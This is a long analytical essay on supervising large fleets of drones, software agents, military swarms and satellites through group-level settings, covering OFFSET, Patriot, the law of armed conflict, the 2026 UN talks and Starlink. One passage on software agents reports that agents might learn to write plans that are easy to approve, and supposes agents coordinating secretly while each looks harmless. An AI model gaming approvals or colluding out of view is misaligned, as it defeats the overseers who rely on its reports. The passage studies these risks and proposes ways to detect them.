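In the studies of recovery, a person usually had to resume one task by hand. A supervisor of 100 drones cannot take over all of them by hand, since she can direct only a few at a time. If the shared setting fails, she needs another command that covers the whole group, such as to hover, return home or go back to the last value of c that worked.

How much of the response to a failure should be left to the supervisor depends on how fast the failure develops. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where shutting down is simple and cheap. A person can shut the process down if it can safely run for several minutes while she works out what is happening. A failure that develops within seconds needs a reliable automatic response, and if engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says they should not build the process. Cheap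 drones over open pasture could simply land, but landing at once over a town might be more dangerous than staying in the air, so the designer would have to choose safe landing places beforehand.

The supervisor will still occasionally have to handle a single drone. Bainbridge suggests that operators should control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. Flying one of the 100 drones for ten minutes would take little away from the search and would show the supervisor what conditions the drones face. She can't practise for every fault, since nobody can simulate one they don't know about, but she can practise general ways of diagnosing problems. Bainbridge adds that the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because their operators so rarely have to intervene.

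### People who supervise software agents

Programmers and office workers now face similar problems with software agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. In one study they cite, experienced developers assumed that an agent's plan was a reliable guide to what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues also fear that if developers train agents on such approvals, the agents will learn to write plans that are easy to approve. Their position paper includes no new experiment, and they present this feedback loop as a possibility.

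One remedy is to ask for approval less often. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) examines 50 "loop specifications" from a public catalogue. These are reusable instructions that give a coding agent a goal, a way to check its work and a rule for stopping. Writing one resembles setting a norm, because the person defines acceptable work in advance and leaves the steps to the agent. Human approval appears in 36 per cent of the specifications, mostly where an action is destructive or financial, or affects live or external systems. Macedo supports this placement, arguing that people trust plausible plans too readily and that their approval should be reserved for irreversible steps. This figure applies only to the catalogue, which is not a random sample and which Macedo classified by hand. It also does not measure whether the approvals prevented any mistakes.

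Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to check how many a reviewer catches. If she catches 12 of 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from about 40 to 80 per cent, and even at 80 per cent she would miss one error in five. Bainbridge advised against artificially increasing computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Organisations could reduce that risk by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and identifying those errors afterwards.

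Reviewing agents one at a time can also miss what they do together. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a task shared by several agents can fail because one does not pass on information that another needs. Unwanted cooperation could be just as hard to spot. If 1,000 software agents that are supposed to work in isolation began to exchange messages and coordinate, any one agent's record might show only two or three harmless-looking messages. A supervisor would get a clearer warning from a count of messages between all the agents, which should be zero.

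## Defence: the case for and against group-level command

Armed forces have the same reasons as anyone else to want one person supervising many machines. They also face enemies who jam their radios, and laws that limit whom they may attack. The case for moving a military supervisor up to the group level rests on four claims:

- Armed forces will have more machines than one person can direct individually.
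- Individual orders often come too late, and jamming can block them altogether.
- A shared setting changes a group's behaviour predictably.
- A commander can exercise her responsibility through such settings.

Large numbers of agents, speed and jamming are reasons to give up orders to individual agents. Whether group-level command is good enough to replace those orders depends on how predictable it is and whether someone can be held accountable for the results.

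### More machines than one person can direct

At a fan-out of five, directing 100 drones individually would take 20 supervisors. The best field evidence that one person can manage that many comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), the programme behind the exercises with 100 robots. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) says the programme began in 2017 and held six field experiments, and that its vision was for small infantry units to use large teams of flying and ground robots.

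Adams and colleagues studied the last experiment, in November 2021, at an army training town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. Two commanders took turns, each wearing a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the town. Neither could see the vehicles directly. The team wrote a plan in phases before each mission, and the commander started each phase with a signal. The commander could then add tactics, such as inspecting the outside of a building. For each tactic, the commander could name the vehicles, pick a labelled group, or let a program called the dispatcher choose suitable vehicles nearby.

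Both commanders said that naming vehicles added to their workload. One called it tedious and error-prone, and said that whenever they could not rely on the dispatcher, they were "stuck in the mud" and had no attention left for higher-level tasks. These accounts support group-level command and come from people who had tried both methods with real robots. But there were only two commanders, and the team did not run the same mission with individual orders only.

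Adams and colleagues estimated commanders' workload every five seconds, partly from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, on a scale where 60 out of 100 counts as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2 per cent were in overload, or about half an hour in 17 hours. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. The noise meter also failed for much of the time. Average values hide peaks, so the commanders may have been overloaded more than 3.2 per cent of the time.

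Both commanders had also helped develop the system and normally used it for three to eight hours a week. A soldier with only a short training course might find the work harder.

The figure of 100 robots includes simulated vehicles. On the main days of data collection, the swarm usually had 81 to 93 physical vehicles, and 30 to 125 simulated ones brought the total above 100. The largest shift had 140 physical vehicles, but the two commanders divided that swarm between them. One found the work easier than usual, while the other found it harder because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing near the boundary.

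As with the Predator, there was still work on the ground. Other people changed the batteries, watched for accidents and ran the dispatcher.

Simulated hostile forces put so many vehicles out of action that the team stationed someone with a Bluetooth device at the launch area to revive them. Printed tags stood in for fighters, civilians and everything else the vehicles had to recognise. A vehicle read the number on a tag and looked up its meaning in a table, so the swarm never had to tell a civilian from a fighter by appearance or behaviour. Adams and colleagues accept that a system with less reliable recognition might increase the commander's workload. They had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the images were poor and the network had too little capacity.

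OFFSET shows that one trained person can deploy about 100 vehicles through plans and tactics, but not that the same person could judge 100 attacks.

Steering drones and deciding whether to attack are different workloads. One person could not steer 100 drones, but if they report six sightings an hour that call for a decision, she can spend ten minutes on each. With 60 sightings an hour she has one minute for each, and with 600 she has six seconds. Having many drones is a good reason to set their search areas and spacing as a group, but it is a reason to give up individual decisions about attacks only if those decisions are also too numerous.

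### Claims about vehicles per operator

Developers have reported or aimed for even higher ratios. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system and examines whether one operator can command more than 150 autonomous vehicles in tactical manoeuvres. Like Adams and colleagues, the system's developers were testing their own work. Such results can still be correct, but developers choose the missions, train the operators and know which features to avoid.

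Independent evidence has lagged behind. In *Human Factors Issues and Challenges In Research on ‘Many-Agent’ Control Applications*, Miller, Adams and colleagues (2021) described human control of 50 or more agents in real conditions as novel and understudied, while many organisations were rushing to deploy them.

Wartime ratios are harder to interpret than trial results. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays a Reuters report from November 2026, reports concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, with varying degrees of human oversight. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. Ten drones per operator could mean that one person approves everything the drones do,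 or that one person launched them and had no further contact.

A manufacturer's vehicle-to-operator ratio is useful only if buyers also know how many vehicles were active at once, how many of those were simulated, and how many other people kept them running. Buyers also need to know which decisions the operator made and whether anyone was jamming the radio. Without the details about simulated vehicles and ground staff, OFFSET's result would sound as if one person had replaced 100 pilots.

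### When individual orders are too slow

The JAPCC, an air power centre linked to NATO, expects threats to become faster and harder to identify, and concludes that the faster the fighting, the more people will be "on the loop". It uses the phrase in the veto sense, meaning that software proposes a solution and a member of a fighter's crew can refuse it or choose another. The JAPCC would keep people in the loop at well-staffed headquarters with more time. It would let software act without a person only in exceptional cases defined beforehand, such as missile defence.

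Speed is a good reason to let a machine act without waiting for permission, but a weaker reason for group-level supervision, because the supervisor needs time to choose a setting and the group needs time to respond. In an emergency, a setting helps only if the supervisor chose it beforehand, when she knew less about the situation.

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) describe this as a shift of human judgement from the moment of action to design and authorisation. They point out that delay used to force people to pause and reflect. Software removes much of that delay, which gives people less opportunity to notice that something is wrong.

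During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, units operating the American Patriot air-defence system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) credit Patriot with successfully engaging ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars in a fully automatic mode that operators monitored. They also call the number of friendly-fire engagements unacceptable, and attribute these engagements to misclassified radar tracks.

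The Army's boards of inquiry concluded that training had contributed, and criticised the air-defence community for practices that "emphasize rote drills rather than high-level judgment". Hawley and colleagues explain that crews learned facts about the system and which buttons to press, but had too little practice in deciding what a situation required. *Human control of AI systems* (Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo, 2024) adds that the Army admitted it had no Patriot training standards and that its procedures for autonomous operation were unclear. The paper also reports that operators often lost awareness of the aircraft they were tracking.

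These accidents are relevant to group-level command because Hawley and colleagues describe the new operator's job in similar terms. Traditional operators dealt with one target after another, whereas a supervisor adjusts "global aspects of the process" so that the computer handles the individual targets properly. A Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode changes, with one action, how the system treats every track.

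A supporter of group-level command could fairly reply that these operators had the veto role, which is a different job. But if the computer has classified a friendly aircraft as a missile, no setting for the whole group will correct that one track, so someone or something still has to check it.

Hawley and colleagues considered air defence too complex for a return to manual control. They wanted skilled operators who interact with the system fairly continuously, though they admitted that this seems to contradict the purpose of automating it. Operators should also be able to return to handling individual targets when necessary. For training, they recommended realistic scenarios, a review after each exercise, and enough time to develop expertise. Skilled people can keep track of a situation with less effort and recover their understanding faster after an interruption. An army that moves its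 supervisors up to the group level to reduce staffing may therefore have to spend more on each supervisor.

### When orders cannot get through

Jamming hampers individual orders more than group settings. If the radio works for only one minute in every ten and each order takes fifteen seconds, the supervisor can redirect four drones each time and needs about four hours to reach all 100. She can change the group setting c with a single message.

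A group-level command still has to reach each drone. If each of 100 drones has a 60 per cent chance of being in contact at each attempt, 40 will miss the first message on average. If the operator repeats it, about 16 will still have the old value after the second attempt and about six after the third. In the meantime, she needs to know which drones have confirmed the change.

OFFSET's commanders faced a milder version of this problem. Vehicles needed a line of sight to the base station and sometimes lost contact. On one occasion, the information on the commander's display was at least half a minute old. The commander kept assigning tasks and said afterwards, "We were flying blind." Such a delay matters less for an instruction to search a district than for an order to turn a particular vehicle left, but in both cases the commander has to wait to see whether it worked.

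Broken communications are therefore mainly a reason to give good instructions beforehand. Armies have long relied on such instructions. One example is commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and intended result. It allows subordinates to act sensibly when the plan no longer fits the situation and they cannot ask for guidance. The Marine Corps Association's *Simple Orders in Complex Warfare* argues that the more likely communications are to fail, the more responsibility commanders have to state their intent clearly.

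### How well subordinates understand what their commander wants

Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer and researcher, tested this in four American battalions. Each battalion commander wrote an order, including a statement of intent, and four company commanders planned their part of the operation from it. Shattuck then gave them two reports of unexpected developments. In one, a company could no longer carry out its task but could still serve the battalion's larger aim. In the other, it had finished its task easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected each company to do, and then compared this with what the company commanders had decided. With 16 company commanders and two reports, there were 32 decisions:

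| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Matched the battalion commander's answer | 11 |
| Matched, but only because the company commander had misread the information | 3 |
| Differed substantially, though the battalion commander accepted it as being on the right lines | 3 |
| Did not match | 15 |

The battalion commanders counted 17 matches (53 per cent), and Shattuck counted 11 (34 per cent). Company commanders who matched had generally gone back to the statement of intent, while the others generally had not. Some of the others stuck to their original task even when events elsewhere threatened the whole operation.

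Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, objects in *Mission Command* (2009), a review of such research, that Shattuck tested the wrong thing. Shattuck asked whether subordinates chose the same action as their commander, but intent is supposed to leave them free to choose a different action that serves the same purpose. The three decisions on the right lines may well have met that standard. Adding them to the 11 matches gives 14 of 32, or 44 per cent, and some of the 15 mismatches might also have qualified. The study is strong evidence that American officers in the same battalion often expected different actions, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstood the purpose.

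Subordinates have to use their own judgement because no plan covers everything. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and David Woods explain that a distant supervisor's procedures are often inadequate for unexpected local conditions, so the people on the spot adapt them to fit what they think the supervisor intended. A commander can improve these guesses. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, Winner, Freeman and colleagues (2007) had people rank possible actions in a simulated law-enforcement task, and found that leaders and subordinates interpreted intent more similarly when the leader's values were explicit.

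### Power to the edge

The command researchers Alberts and Hayes, as summarised by Stewart, classify armies by how much they leave to subordinates. Some are "order specific" and issue regular, detailed orders, as Soviet forces did. Others, like the Israeli army, are "mission specific" and exercise little central control. Between these extremes, British headquarters state objectives in general terms, while American ones explain more about how to reach them. Alberts and Hayes found that the British style often needed only a third as much detail.

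In their 2003 book *Power to the Edge*, Alberts and Hayes argue that the people at the edge of an organisation, who deal directly with the outside world, should be given information and the authority to act. Commanders would shape the conditions in which those people work instead of directing their actions. This is close to Hexmoor's idea of a man on the loop, although the agents here are people.

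Giving subordinate units wide freedom can leave them poorly coordinated. In the 1956 Sinai campaign, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades wide independence and little coordination, and at one point an entire brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later saw his heavy reliance on improvisation as a mistake. Stewart declines to call either command style superior and notes that detailed direction can be appropriate.

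### Where the comparison with soldiers fails

A shared setting resembles commander's intent because the commander states it once and subordinates apply it where she cannot see. But a caution setting of c = 2 specifies only how heavily a drone should weigh risk, not the purpose of the search. Suppose the aim is to find a missing patrol, and a flare goes up 300 metres outside drone 17's search area. A soldier who knew the aim would go and look, or at least report the flare, but the drone will continue along its route unless its designer planned for flares.

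Although the supervisor sends few instructions, the drone is under very detailed orders in the sense that its program fixes how it makes every choice. When an army moves decisions to its edge, the people there can reconsider the plan, whereas a drone follows rules that a designer wrote earlier, somewhere else.

People also fill in what a commander leaves out. The researcher Gary Klein divided statements of intent into several elements, including the purpose, the desired outcome and "anti-goals" (results to avoid). In the studies that Stewart compares, Australian officers rated anti-goals the least important element, and American officers included them least often. Soldiers can often do without them because they already know that their commander does not want a village flattened to clear one roadblock. Machines lack this shared background, so anti-goals may be the most important part of their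 instructions.

Machines have one advantage over officers in that a supervisor need not wonder whether one drone has misread c, because all the drones put the same number into the same formula. Shattuck's company commanders, however, read the same order and reached different conclusions. But the drones also share any mistake in the formula, whereas 16 officers are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

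A soldier can also question an order, and can face trial for obeying one that is clearly unlawful. This is part of why commanders can trust subordinates with general instructions. A drone can block an action that breaks a rule in its program, but it cannot be held responsible for what it does.

### Predictable on average

Whether a supervisor can rely on a group-level setting depends on what she needs to predict. Density control, for instance, determines the average share of a group in each region, but not where any one agent is. A commander can work with such averages if she needs drones to keep watch over most of a valley, but not if she needs to know what a particular drone will do when it meets a civilian lorry.

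The averages also depend on the agents' errors being independent. An enemy who learns to mislead one drone may be able to mislead every drone with the same software, and will choose the moment when that does the most damage. A figure from peacetime trials can then be badly wrong under the conditions in which the commander needs it.

Vehicles in a large swarm can block one another even without an enemy. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, studied the traffic jams that formed as teams tried to launch up to 250 vehicles from a small area. Blocked vehicles could not complete their tactics. Before the last exercise, the developers adjusted the swarm's constraints to reduce congestion without making launches less safe. They recorded the blockages during the exercise and afterwards checked whether simulation was a valid way to study them.

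Testing the whole group this way makes sense for congestion, because developers can simulate their own vehicles, but they know far less about how an opponent will behave. A commander should therefore trust a setting that spaces drones on their way to a search area more than one that governs how they react to an enemy.

### What the law asks of each attack

The most serious objection concerns responsibility. International humanitarian law, which applies in armed conflict, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. Anews points out that these rules already cover autonomous weapons.

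The duties apply to particular attacks. Whether the expected harm to civilians is disproportionate depends on who is near the target at the time and how much the attack would achieve. Attacking a military vehicle may be lawful in an empty field but unlawful beside a full school. With a group setting, a person can authorise many attacks before anyone knows these facts. The person who activates the weapons may not know exactly what they will strike, when or where.

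One reply is that a commander can limit what she authorises:

| Limit | What she can judge beforehand | What may still change |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Whether civilians live, work or travel there | People may flee into it |
| Time | Whether her information will still be current | Events may move faster than she expects |
| Type of target | Whether that type is military | The system may misidentify an object, or civilians may be near it |

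Tight limits bring a general authorisation closer to a decision about one attack. A commander who allows a system to engage one type of target for ten minutes in an empty stretch of sea may know nearly all the relevant facts. She would know very few of them if she allowed it for a week in a city. The objection therefore does not rule out every group-level authorisation, but it becomes stronger as the area, the period and the number of civilians increase.

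Tsamados and colleagues describe a related proposal, the "moral operational design domain". Designers would specify the conditions in which a system may operate, and a person would have to intervene when those conditions were not met. Tsamados and colleagues doubt that anyone can specify such conditions fully in a complex environment. The proposal also works only if the system can detect that conditions have changed and someone can reach it.

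This second requirement matters legally because the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions on international armed conflicts requires the parties to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. A supervisor who sets limits and then loses contact cannot do either. A short time limit reduces the danger, because the authorisation expires even if she cannot revoke it.

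### Who is responsible for a mistake

Another reply to the responsibility objection is that a commander can answer for results she could foresee, even if she could not name each target. Suppose that tests show a system choosing a wrong target once in 200 attacks. In a single attack, the chance of an error is 0.5 per cent. Over 400 attacks, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.995^400 ≈ 0.87

or 87 per cent. The commander does not know which attack will go wrong, but she can hardly claim to be surprised that one did. Foreseeability therefore supports holding her responsible. It also makes a large authorisation harder to defend, because she accepted an error that was close to certain.

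Whether an error violates the law also depends on what she knew and what precautions were feasible. But she has to assess the whole authorisation because, as the calculation shows, a risk that looks small for one attack may not be small for the group.

Command responsibility is another way to hold a commander to account, but it fits machines badly. She can be criminally liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. A drone cannot commit a crime, so when it causes harm there is no subordinate's crime for her to answer for. It is simpler to judge her own decision to use that system, with that setting, in that place.

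Even then, the supervisor and the designer may share the blame with the official who approved the system and the senior commander who defined the area. Annett and Giordano warn that responsibility spreads as autonomy increases. They propose keeping records that investigators can audit, making outputs understandable to people, and requiring a human decision when a situation escalates past a defined threshold. But records would not establish how much each person should have known.

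### What counts as meaningful human control

Individual approval faces an objection too. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which argued that an operator who is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve strikes exercises little judgement, if any. People can also exercise judgement through automation, for instance by deciding in advance what it may do.

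That is a strong point against having a supervisor approve a recommendation every few seconds. Someone who spends an hour studying an area and setting limits may well give the decision more thought. But even an inattentive operator can refuse a particular strike, which a supervisor who sees only the group's settings cannot do. The comparison also omits a third option, since an army could carry out fewer strikes and give a person enough time to consider each one.

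Firlej and Taeihagh distinguish "direct" human control, such as the ability to override a machine, from "indirect" control, which concerns how far people can trust the machine's performance. Their indirect control relies heavily on design and testing before use, whereas indirect supervision continues while the system runs. Testing can justify some confidence in a system, but it does not let anyone respond when conditions change.

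Many campaigners and governments call for "meaningful human control". The phrase means more than the presence of a person, but it has no agreed definition. Read strictly, it requires a person to understand and decide on each attack, while a broader reading allows a person to control a set of attacks by limiting their place, duration and targets. Annett and Giordano take the broader view in their definition of meaningful involvement. They accept the ability to understand, allow, challenge or override a system either at the point of decision or through authority over its design.

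Group-level command of attacks can satisfy only the broader reading, but group-level command of movement and searching can be compatible with both readings if a person still decides on each attack. Colonel Baker planned such an arrangement, in which one pilot would lead a fleet while people continued to decide on airstrikes. The US government avoids the word "control". According to Firlej and Taeihagh, it considers the word misleading and too restrictive because it may imply that a weapon must depend on constant human input.

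### The UN talks in 2026

Governments have not settled the question. They discuss it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference in Geneva ended early on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the members gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be legally binding.

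Khaama Press reports that around 100 countries wanted to go further and supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had formally proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. The convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) adds that Russian objections over procedure had forced several meetings to be cancelled earlier in the week.

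The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and pointed to a UN General Assembly committee resolution from the previous month, in which 163 states had called for negotiations.

The Red Cross wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. For large groups of machines, much would depend on how the experts define "unpredictable". A commander may be able to predict how many drones will be in each part of an area and roughly how often they will make a mistake, but not any single attack. Some swarms could avoid the prohibition if the definition applies to the group as a whole, but if it applies to each attack, a commander would need limits tight enough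 to know in advance what each machine could strike.

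## Space: the case for and against group-level operation

Spacecraft operators, like armed forces, have more and more machines to supervise. They rarely have to distinguish civilians from combatants, but some of their spacecraft are millions of kilometres away, and they cannot retrieve one that breaks down.

### How space changes the supervisor's job

A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on where Earth and Mars are in their orbits. Suppose a rover moving at five centimetres a second sends a picture of a hole ahead, and a driver on Earth orders it to stop as soon as she sees the picture. Between sending the picture and receiving the order, the rover would travel about 13 centimetres on the Moon and 18 to 132 metres on Mars.

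Satellites close to Earth have almost no signal delay, but a ground station can reach one only while it is above the horizon. At an altitude of 575 kilometres, a satellite circles the Earth every 96 minutes and stays in a station's view for at most about 12 minutes. Operators can extend contact time by using more stations or relaying messages through other satellites.

Satellite fleets also differ from drone fleets in size, predictability of motion and the consequences of a loss. The largest constellation, SpaceX's Starlink internet service, has more than 10,000 satellites. Satellites' orbits are predictable enough for operators to be warned of most collisions in advance. When two satellites do collide, they leave fragments in orbit that can destroy others, whereas the wreckage of a drone falls to the ground.

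| Condition | Reason for indirect supervision | Reason for direct intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | An order about a single move may arrive too late | A plan for next week can wait for approval |
| Short contact windows | One setting takes less radio time than thousands of orders | People can review plans between contacts |
| Thousands of satellites | Individual orders would take more staff as the fleet grew | A broken satellite still needs its own diagnosis |
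| Predictable motion | A simple rule can handle most close approaches | Early warning gives a person time to decide |
| Permanent losses | A spacecraft may have to react before anyone on Earth knows | A rare and irreversible step deserves a separate decision |

How soon someone has to decide is more important than how far away the spacecraft is. In *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, Hobbs and Li (2023) consider human approval more appropriate when decisions are far apart, as in planning a trajectory. They suggest that a system may have to run without human involvement where regular communication is impossible. A supervisor on Earth can therefore approve next week's course change for a spacecraft at Mars, but she cannot stop a rover there in time to keep it from driving into a hole. The delay also matters when she changes a setting for a whole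 group, since she may have to wait 44 minutes for the first sign that the change has worked.

### A thousand spacecraft in the asteroid belt

NASA researchers proposed almost complete independence for a swarm called ANTS (Autonomous Nano-Technology Swarm). Curtis, Rilee and colleagues (2003), in *Use of Swarm Intelligence in Spacecraft Constellations for the Resource Exploration*, describe how 1,000 spacecraft of one kilogram each would use solar sails to reach the asteroid belt in about three years. Nine hundred would be workers, each with one scientific instrument, and the rest would be rulers and messengers. The survey would run as follows:

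1. Workers with wide-angle cameras look for asteroids. Nobody selects these in advance, and NASA's *PAM*, a page on the mission, calls them "targets of opportunity".
2. Workers with suitable instruments form a team. A "petrologist" team, for example, combines a camera with X-ray, infrared and gamma-ray instruments to identify the minerals.
3. The team models the asteroid's gravity, plans its own orbits and observes for about a month.
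4. Rulers coordinate the teams, while messengers store the results. When there is enough data, a messenger carries it back towards Earth.

Curtis and colleagues wanted to study 1,000 asteroids a year, which would require teams at 80 to 100 asteroids at any time. People would choose the scientific goals and write the rules before departure. After that they would neither approve actions nor hold a veto, so they would be designers rather than supervisors.

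Curtis and colleagues argue that keeping a human controller in the loop "gains little", because even small departures from full autonomy create work for people and raise the cost. This is convincing for approvals, since staff would have to follow up to 100 separate investigations. It is weaker for group settings. One monthly instruction to every team to prioritize asteroids with water would take little work, and a half-hour delay would not matter in a month of observation.

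Finding out whether the setting has worked is harder. If a messenger takes as long to return as the swarm took to get there, its news is two to three years old when it arrives. In a ten-year mission, people could correct a setting only two or three times after seeing the results. It would help if the swarm also sent a short radio summary, such as the number of asteroids studied and spacecraft lost. ANTS has not flown, and the plan assumes that the spacecraft start from a crewed deep-space outpost that does not exist.

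### Agreement among the Starling satellites

NASA has tested a more modest form of autonomy on Starling, a group of four small satellites launched in July 2023. One experiment, Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy, let the satellites decide together what to observe. They studied the ionosphere, a layer of charged particles high in the atmosphere, by measuring its effect on signals from GPS satellites.

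According to Adams and Frank (2024), in *The Distributed Spacecraft Autonomy (DSA)*, each satellite could usually see 10 to 20 GPS satellites. The researchers limited it to a few of these signals, for example four, so that the group had to choose. Over the equator, the satellites tried to cover as many different signals as possible. Near the poles, a satellite that found a dense patch of particles told the others, which could then watch the same patch. They repeated these steps every second:

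1. Each satellite takes its measurements and broadcasts them to the others.
2. Once all of them have the same information, each calculates the best division of signals for the whole group.
3. Each observes the signals assigned to it and broadcasts the result.

A number in the calculation, α, sets the relative weight of two kinds of reward, presumably one for exploring widely and one for concentrating on a known feature. Like the drones' caution setting, it changes the group's priorities without commanding any individual satellite.

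In *Starling CubeSat Swarm Technology Demonstration Flight Results*, Miller, Adams and colleagues (2024) counted the satellites as agreeing when all had the same plan. In one test, they agreed in 893 of 2,709 one-second cycles, about a third. After a disagreement, they took two seconds on average to agree again and 46 seconds at worst, well within the goal of five minutes. Only three satellites took part, because the fourth had a radio fault and never received the software.

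People set the rules for this experiment but did not approve individual choices, so they supervised at the group level. NASA says the satellites made measurements that might have been missed if an operator had had to instruct each one. The risk was low, however, because the satellites sent all their GPS data to the ground regardless of what they chose.

The team kept people in the loop for manoeuvres because these could cause a collision. The onboard software wrote a plan and sent it down at the next ground contact. Staff checked whether the new path came too close to other objects and gave a "Go" or "No Go". If they approved the plan, they sent up the commands that allowed it to run, 24 hours after the software had written it.

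The first plan, in February 2024, required a total change in speed of 4.56 metres per second, more than seven times the limit of 0.6. Miller and colleagues found that the navigation software miscalculated the tilt and orientation of the orbit. After they switched to another source of GPS data, the plans met every limit. However, a test run with the controls disconnected showed that the software sent its commands at the wrong times. The formation carried out none of the software's plans during the main mission, and people steered it from the ground.

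These faults are a good reason to check manoeuvres before they happen. But a numerical limit exposed the first fault and a dry run exposed the timing fault, so the case for having a person approve every plan is less clear. An operator could apply the same limit to 1,000 satellites without extra staff.

NASA's *What is Starling*, a page revised in March 2026, reports that in a later test a Starling satellite accepted responsibility for avoiding a Starlink satellite, then planned and flew the manoeuvre autonomously. The close approach was simulated, so a mistake would not have caused that collision.

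### One threshold for 10,000 satellites

Starlink's satellites already avoid collisions automatically. In its latest report to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator that licenses them, SpaceX (2026) describes how this works:

1. A US military unit, the 19th Space Defense Squadron, compares the predicted paths of objects in orbit. It uses radar tracking and forecasts from the satellites' operators.
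2. If two objects may come too close, a warning goes to the satellite through a shared service, Space-Track.org.
3. The satellite moves if the probability of a collision is above 3 in 10 million, or if the expected distance is too small.

Many other operators act only above 1 in 10,000, which SpaceX describes as the industry standard. The number of manoeuvres has risen quickly:

| Six months ending | Starlink manoeuvres |
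|---|---|
| November 2024 | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

The first two figures come from *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (Advanced Television, 2025). The third, from *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026), is the sum of 65,137 manoeuvres by SpaceX's first generation of satellites and 142,015 by its second. Traffic does not explain the whole increase, because SpaceX also lowered its threshold for manoeuvring during the period when the number of manoeuvres almost tripled (de Selding, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May*).

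The latest total is about 1,140 manoeuvres a day, or one every 76 seconds. If a person spent 15 minutes approving each, 12 people would have to be on duty at all times, which takes about 50 staff on 40-hour weeks. A large company could pay for that, so the better argument against approval is that the approvers would have little to add. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs an association for space safety, told Pultarova that changes in air drag make the predicted probabilities very inaccurate, and that operators lack the tools to distinguish a real threat from "statistical confusion".

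SpaceX's staff therefore act at the group level in routine avoidance, choosing the threshold that each satellite applies to its own encounters. SpaceX does not state in its report whether anyone can veto a manoeuvre. People still handle some cases individually, and SpaceX coordinated with other operators hundreds of times in the six months.

### What a lower threshold buys

A hypothetical fleet of 10,000 satellites shows the trade-off. Suppose it has these close approaches in a year:

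- 1,000 with a collision probability of 1 in 5,000;
- 20,000 with a probability of 1 in 100,000;
- 300,000 with a probability of 1 in a million;
- 2 million with a probability of 1 in 10 million.

If no satellite ever manoeuvred, the expected number of collisions would be 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9 a year. We assume for now that a manoeuvre removes the danger completely.

| Satellites move above | Manoeuvres a year | Manoeuvres per satellite | Expected collisions a year |
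|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| 1 in 200,000 | 21,000 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 in 10 million | 321,000 | 32 | 0.2 |

Each reduction in risk takes more manoeuvres than the one before. Going from the first threshold to the second takes 100,000 extra manoeuvres for each collision prevented, and going from the second to the third takes a million. To remove the last 0.2, each satellite would have to move 232 times a year. Every manoeuvre uses fuel and can interrupt the satellite's work, and nearly all of them prove unnecessary. Sgobba says satellites are often "dodging ghosts" and shortening their lives.

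The fleet's supervisor has to decide how much fuel a smaller chance of collision is worth. She has to judge the total risk, as a commander does when authorising many attacks at once.

In practice, a manoeuvre also leaves some risk. Hugh Lewis, an expert on space sustainability, puts it at about 1 in a million. The chance of at least one collision in a million manoeuvres would then be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63

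or 63 per cent. Lewis expects Starlink to reach a million manoeuvres in total as early as June 2027. His figure for the remaining risk can only be approximate, since it is higher than the level at which SpaceX's satellites start to move. At 1 in 10 million, the chance would be just under 10 per cent. The fleet's risk still grows with the number of manoeuvres, and a lower threshold cannot remove it.

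### Telescopes and crews

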